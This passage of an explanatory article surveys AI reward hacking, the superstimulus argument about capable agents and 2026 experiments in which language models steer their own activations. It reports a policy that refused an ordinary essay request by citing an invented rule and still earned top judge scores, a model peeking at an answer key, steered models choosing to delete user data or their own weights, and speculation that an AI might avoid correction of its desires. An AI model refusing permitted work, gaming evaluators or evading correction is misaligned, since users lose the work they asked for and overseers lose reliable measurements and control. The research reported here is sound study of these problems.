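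This ranking depends on a gold judge that also answered without reasoning and may have favored similar judges. When the researchers asked a different model to compare the best outputs, it preferred those from the non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The high ratings also did not reflect a loss of variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated version of a policy began with the same line.

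Liu and colleagues found no decline with some reasoning judges. Policies trained with judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, which had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its verdicts, kept improving according to the gold judge. Judges trained to reason without those written examples led to the usual rise and fall. This fits Raychev and colleagues' results, since their judges had no such examples either.

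When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, a policy built on Llama 3.1 8B refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave this response 9 out of 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them used the same strategy. Rewriting the judge's instructions to forbid it did not help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a widely used benchmark, where the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

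An answer with the highest possible score therefore contained no essay. The gold score did not decline, because the policy had also moved outside the range where the gold judge was reliable. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might no longer hold once policies could manipulate the reward model, but considered the models of 2022 too weak to do so. By 2026, a policy with 8 billion parameters had learned by trial and error a strategy that fooled a judge with about 120 billion parameters.

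## Whether an agent would seek its own extremes

In most of the earlier cases, something other than the system with the value scale found the extreme. Biologists built the green egg, a gradient search produced the euphoric images, and reinforcement learning pushed policies toward answers that a reward model overrated. Some researchers expect a capable AI to search for such extremes itself and to remake the world to suit a scale that was reliable only in training. Others think this misdescribes how values work in an agent. The dispute is mostly theoretical, but in 2026 several groups let language models adjust their own internal states.

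### From ripe fruit to sweets

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, discussed candy bars in a 2007 essay, *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*. Human taste evolved among foods such as ripe fruit, in which sweetness was a good sign of nutrition, but it responds even more strongly to candy. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares applied the comparison to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

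1. Training selects for behavior, and many different preferences lead to the same good behavior on the training examples.
2. A system therefore tends to acquire preferences for things that accompanied success in training, as sweetness accompanied nutrition.
3. A more capable system has more options, including things it can invent.
4. It chooses among them by its own preferences, whatever its developers intended.
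5. The options it likes best are then probably unlike anything in training, and they may lack what the developers wanted.

The artificial sweetener sucralose illustrates the last step. It tastes far sweeter than sugar but provides almost no energy. People who use it know that it doesn't nourish them, and many buy it for that reason, so understanding where a preference came from doesn't make the preference go away.

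The first two steps fit the earlier example of three functions that agree on all the training data. The last step also requires that the preference still be rising outside the training range and that the agent's other preferences not hold it back. Human taste only partly meets these conditions. Most people find a drink unpleasant past a certain sweetness, and they also care about their health, so they eat dessert but don't live on sugar. Food companies also did much of the searching by testing recipes on customers, whereas in the argument about AI, one agent both invents the options and chooses among them.

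### Values that guide the search

In a series of 2022 essays, including *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, the AI researcher Alex Turner and collaborators objected to a common picture of planning in which an agent scores every possible plan and carries out the one with the highest score. Turner agrees that such an agent would tend to find mistakes in its own scoring, but thinks people don't plan this way and AI systems don't have to either. On this view, a value is a learned influence that becomes active in certain situations and affects which plans the agent thinks of and which one it picks. For example, someone who cares about a friend thinks of ways to help the friend, rather than searching for whatever would most strongly excite the part of their brain that judges friendships.

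Turner compares two children. One cares about working hard at school, and the other cares about doing whatever an imagined version of his mother would rate most highly. Only the second child has a reason to look for behavior that the imagined mother would wrongly rate highly.

An agent that understands itself may also avoid experiences that would change what it wants. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes says he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. He might want cigarettes very much if he were a smoker, but he makes the decision with the desires of a nonsmoker. For the same reason, a person campaigning to prevent nuclear war would refuse a drug that made them perfectly content with the world as it is, because they would then stop campaigning.

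Byrnes considers this a strong tendency with exceptions, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they grow older. The tendency protects bad desires as well as good ones. An AI that already wants what its developers intended could keep its values from drifting, which is part of the plan in Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). An AI with the wrong desires could use the same foresight to avoid situations where training would correct them.

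This reply works best when the extreme involves a mistake or an unwanted change. An AI that learned it had mistaken an image of static for a kitten would have a reason to ignore the static from then on. The reply works less well for cases like sweets. A person who eats a candy bar knows what it is and wants it anyway, and an AI could likewise recognize some strange object correctly and still prefer it to everything it saw in training.

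### How much a capable agent must search

Both sides accept that a learned evaluator overrates some inputs, but they disagree about whether a capable agent's planning amounts to a powerful search for inputs that its own evaluator rates highly.

Zack M. Davis's warning in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* assumes an evaluator that drives an enormous search. Davis contrasts the problem with an older fear that programmers would leave something out of an AI's goals. For example, an agent that valued experience but had nothing like boredom might fill the universe with copies of its best experience. Systems that learn from data seem less likely to have such omissions. Image generators give faces nostrils, although no programmer told them to. But a representation can include everything important and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

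Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave flaws he called "weird squiggles", which are inputs from outside the training data that a network still treats as typical. If he is right, self-knowledge offers limited protection, because an agent can't avoid a mistake that looks to it like an ordinary good plan.

An agent's chance of considering a plan that its evaluator badly overrates depends on how it searches. Suppose the evaluator badly overrates one plan in a billion. An agent that considers a thousand random plans for each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting such a plan each time, and a 63% chance over a million decisions. An agent that scores a trillion random plans for a single decision will meet about a thousand overrated ones, and it will choose one of them if it outscores every sound plan. Real agents don't generate plans at random. If an agent's values lead it to think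 of plans like those that worked before, overrated plans may be much rarer than one in a billion among those it considers. They will be far more common if the agent keeps adjusting plans to raise their scores, as activation maximization does with inputs.

An agent that makes only small changes to familiar plans can still leave its training range. On the open-ended scale v = x, an agent that considers only changes of 0.1 and keeps every improvement moves from x = 1 to x = 10 in 90 steps, while on the peaked scale it stops at x = 1. So the shape of the scale still matters under Turner's account, unless the agent has some other reason to stop.

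Byrnes also doubts that a useful AI could keep to familiar behavior. An AI able to compete with or stop dangerous AI systems would have to devise and carry out strategies that nobody has tried. It would often have to evaluate plans outside its training range, but it could do so without favoring whichever plan scored highest.

### Attaching value to a learned concept

Byrnes considers the problem for a hypothetical AI that, like a brain in Byrnes's account, learns about the world and learns what to want through separate processes. The second process keeps adjusting the AI's desires to predict feedback from a fixed reward function. The longer this continues, the better the desires fit the reward function, including its flaws. For example, if the reward depends on human approval, the AI might kidnap people's families to force them to approve. Byrnes therefore asks what would happen if developers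 stopped adjusting the desires at some point.

In a version of this idea that Byrnes proposed in 2023, developers find the concept of "human flourishing" inside the AI and directly give it a very high value. They then prevent further changes to the AI's desires, or make sure that no other desire can become as strong. John Wentworth had made a similar proposal in 2022. Such an AI would have no obvious reason to deceive itself about whether people were flourishing. Byrnes compares it to a person who wants to save the moon from a villain and would gain nothing by convincing themselves that a paper circle taped to the ceiling was the moon.

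Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about the plan because of what he calls concept extrapolation. A concept such as flourishing is a loose bundle of associations that go together in familiar situations. In a new situation, an action may fit some of them very well and others badly. Byrnes's example for corrigibility is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. A person facing such a hard case would keep thinking and consulting their social instincts until they had a view. An AI without those instincts might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that have no value attached and become indifferent to people.

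Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because "human flourishing" partly just means "good". When we ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, we consult our own sense of what is good, so the concept seems to extend to any case. The AI would have only the associations it had learned. More precise concepts might extend more reliably, but Byrnes knows of none that would be precise in any future the AI could create, safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful against other dangerous AI systems.

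Researchers disagree about how bad the resulting failure would be. Byrnes expects an AI that maximizes a learned reward function to fill the galaxy with something as odd as the images that maximize a classifier's units. For an AI with a fixed concept of flourishing, some researchers expect human extinction, while others expect gradual drift or a good future that falls well short of what was possible. Byrnes leans toward the severe outcomes but admits he has no crisp argument for them.

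One commenter replied that models such as Claude already reason in detail about unusual moral cases, using intuitions they acquired in training. The commenter also thinks that human morality comes more from culture than Byrnes allows. For most of history, hardly anyone objected to slavery, even people who saw slaves suffer every day, so instinct alone did not produce the modern view. This weakens the claim that an AI would need human instincts. Byrnes had anticipated the point about current models, noting that good answers about science fiction scenarios are not a real test because the internet is full of such stories. The evidence from language models is therefore encouraging for situations like those people have written about, but a capable agent could create situations unlike them.

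### Letting a model control its own steering

An agent that wanted the highest possible reading on its value scale could act on the scale directly, which researchers call wireheading. Berg and Kaiser tested a simple form of this in OLMo-2-32B, the model whose choices between zones had followed hidden steering.

The researchers told the model that it was in a "technical configuration session". After two ordinary turns, they announced an "adjustment" to its internals without saying what it did, and steered the model for two turns so that it could observe its own behavior. They then cleared the steering and gave the model two tools. One applied the same adjustment to its next response, at an intensity the model could choose, and the other cleared any adjustment. In each of the next eight rounds, the model reported how things were going and could use a tool. The first round was unsteered, but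 from the second round on, the researchers applied the steering by default and the model could override it. They ran 200 conversations in each condition.

| Steering | Share of steered turns on which the model removed it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | 35% |
| Negative, half strength | 21% |
| Positive | 4–5% |
| Random directions | about 7% |

The model removed negative steering far more often than random steering of the same size, so it was not only reacting to being steered. In one conversation, it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences, and removed the steering in the same turn. But unlike the main zone experiments, this design doesn't separate the hidden state from the visible text. Negative steering makes the model's replies bleak, and the model may have used the reset tool because its replies looked faulty.

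The removals are also weak evidence about whether an agent would seek its own extremes. Removing negative steering returns the model to its ordinary state. An agent would prefer that state to the negatively steered one whether its scale kept rising above the ordinary state, leveled off or turned down. To tell these possibilities apart, we need to know whether the model adds positive steering when it is already in its ordinary state.

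The model rarely sought to return to the positive state. After exposure to full positive steering, it applied the adjustment in the first, unsteered round of 13.5% of conversations. Without earlier steering, it did so in 10%, which is a baseline for how often it tried an unknown tool for other reasons, such as curiosity. The difference is about seven conversations in 200 and is not statistically reliable. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −3 to +10 percentage points, so the experiment rules out a strong urge to return to the positive state but not a mild one. The rate after steering in random directions was lower, at 6.5%, but the unfamiliar effects of that steering may have discouraged the model from using the tool.

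The experiment was unlikely to reveal a preference for extremes. The model had only two turns to learn what the adjustment did, and nobody told it that the tool would bring back the same state. It could choose any fraction of the assigned dose but no more, and the researchers had capped that dose at a level where the model still wrote coherent text.

### Models that choose their own doses

In *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (2026), Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the British government's AI Security Institute gave two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, much more freedom. The models could choose a vector and a dose from a menu of 40 steering vectors with names such as "focused", "blissful", "melancholic" and "lsd". They could also call another tool to clear the effects. Most of the work took place over two or three days at a hackathon, and the researchers warn that parts of it are rough.

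In early sessions, where the models could explore freely, they often took doses of steering so large that they could no longer call the tool to clear it. Some got stuck in repetitive and sometimes distressing loops. The researchers added a monitor that cleared the steering the first time a model's text broke down and ended the session the second time. This is the clearest case so far of language models pushing their own activations to an extreme, but it is weak evidence that they wanted to be there, because they had been invited to explore and probably had little idea how strong a dose would be. It does show that an agent can reach an extreme by accident and be unable to return.

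When free to explore, both models most often picked "creative", "focused" and "curious", each about twice as often as any of the others. The names alone could explain this, so Black and Bloom also ran sessions in which the tools did nothing. In those sessions, the models often acted intoxicated. With real steering, the smaller model chose negative vectors about three times as often as it did with the fake tools, and it returned to "melancholic" more often than to several pleasant vectors. The larger model's mix of positive and negative choices hardly changed. An agent trying to raise its own valence should have moved toward the positive vectors after being steered with them, and neither model clearly did.

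In about 1,000 runs on an ordinary task, school mathematics problems, neither model used the vectors to steer itself unless the instructions required it. When steering was required, the smaller model's accuracy fell by up to 42 percentage points, while the larger model's hardly changed.

Frustration had more effect. In another task, a simulated user rejected every answer for five rounds, whether or not it was right. The smaller model steered itself in about 10% of runs when the user was neutral or aggressive, and in up to 68% when the user was sarcastic. The larger model's rate stayed below 10% throughout. The smaller model mostly chose "focused", but its second choice was "dumbed_down", which it had never picked when exploring freely. Black and Bloom suggest that "dumbed_down" may have served as an off switch. Like OLMo's removals, this looks more like a response to a bad situation than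 a search for the best possible state, although making itself duller seems unlikely to help a model whose answers are being rejected.

### Steering toward pain

We might expect a model to work hardest to escape something like pain. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that represents pain specifically, rather than fear or bad news in general. They compared a model's activations for sentences about five kinds of pain, including grief and humiliation, with its activations for sentences about fear, anger, harmless sensations and other controls. The resulting direction separated sentences about pain from the others in all 25 models they tested. When they added it to a model's activations, the model produced statements of failure and worthlessness and hardly mentioned the body.

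They then had three fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models choose between pairs of buttons, some of which promised relief. Without the fine-tuning, the larger models tended to respond that an AI has no feelings instead of doing the task. The first version of the paper, whose title said that models act to relieve the harm, led other researchers to reanalyze the experiment. The October revision, which adds many more controls, concludes that the models did not seek relief. The table gives some of the 32-billion-parameter model's first choices.

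| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Pain direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve its pain instead of flipping a switch connected to nothing | 86% | 81% | 56% |
| Delete the user's photos instead of flipping that switch | 0% | 13% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos instead of turning on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights instead of turning on a lamp | 1.5% | 15% | 88% |

Pain steering made the model less likely to take free relief and far more likely to choose a destructive option that brought it no benefit. Tagliabue and colleagues do not interpret these choices as a preference for harm, because the steering evidently made the harmful option a more likely answer whatever the question was. In another control, they asked the steered model which button would be better to press and which would be worse. On 52% of prompts, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions.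 It never rated the harmful button as better and the harmless one as worse, as would be expected if the steering had reversed its values.

The researchers also gave OLMo-2-32B the reset tool from Berg and Kaiser's experiment. The model used it to remove pain steering on 2% to 5% of turns and random steering on 7% to 9%. In separate runs, it had removed general negative steering on 21% to 35% of turns. A Qwen and a Llama model never used the tool in about 1,400 steered turns each, even though the Llama model described its state as "a crushing, oppressive force that threatens to consume me". The researchers compare this to animals that stop trying to escape after inescapable shocks. The steering may also impair decisions, since it affected choices only within a narrow range of strengths. At half the usual strength, most choices stayed near normal, and at one and a half times that strength,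 choices depended on which button came first.

In either case, OLMo removes negative steering but does not end every state that we would call bad. A model can describe a state as terrible, have a tool that would end it, and not use the tool. A model's description of its internal state is therefore a poor guide to what it will do about that state.

### From inner states to the outside world

All these tests impose a state on a model, which may exaggerate the role such states normally play. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence and found naturally arising states to be weaker and less consistent than steered ones. In the pain study, for example, the unsteered model never chose the destructive button in 560 choices made after a user had insulted or manipulated it, although such conversations do activate the pain direction. But when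 Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected the answers of an unsteered Gemma-3-27B, it showed more frustration and looked at an answer key more often, by 38 percentage points. They expect these states to become more robust as models acquire more coherent goals and work on longer tasks. If so, tests on today's mid-sized models would understate them.

A larger limitation is that the tools in these experiments changed only the model's own activations, while Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with what an agent would do to the world. The campaigner who refuses the blissful drug does so to keep changing the world. Likewise, a capable AI could have no interest in steering itself and still fill its surroundings with things its training never included. Turner's account would predict OLMo's weak interest in positive steering, but that result is also compatible with the superstimulus argument.

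The models that repeatedly chose euphoric images come closer to the outward version, but none of the experiments gave a model the time and means to invent new options, as people did when they moved from fruit to sweets. A more direct test would be to let a capable model make things for its own use over many rounds, then compare them with the inputs that an outside search finds for the same model. If the superstimulus argument is right, the model's creations should drift toward those inputs, whereas if Turner is right, they should stay recognizably close to what the model valued in training, even after it has learned to make things like the search results.
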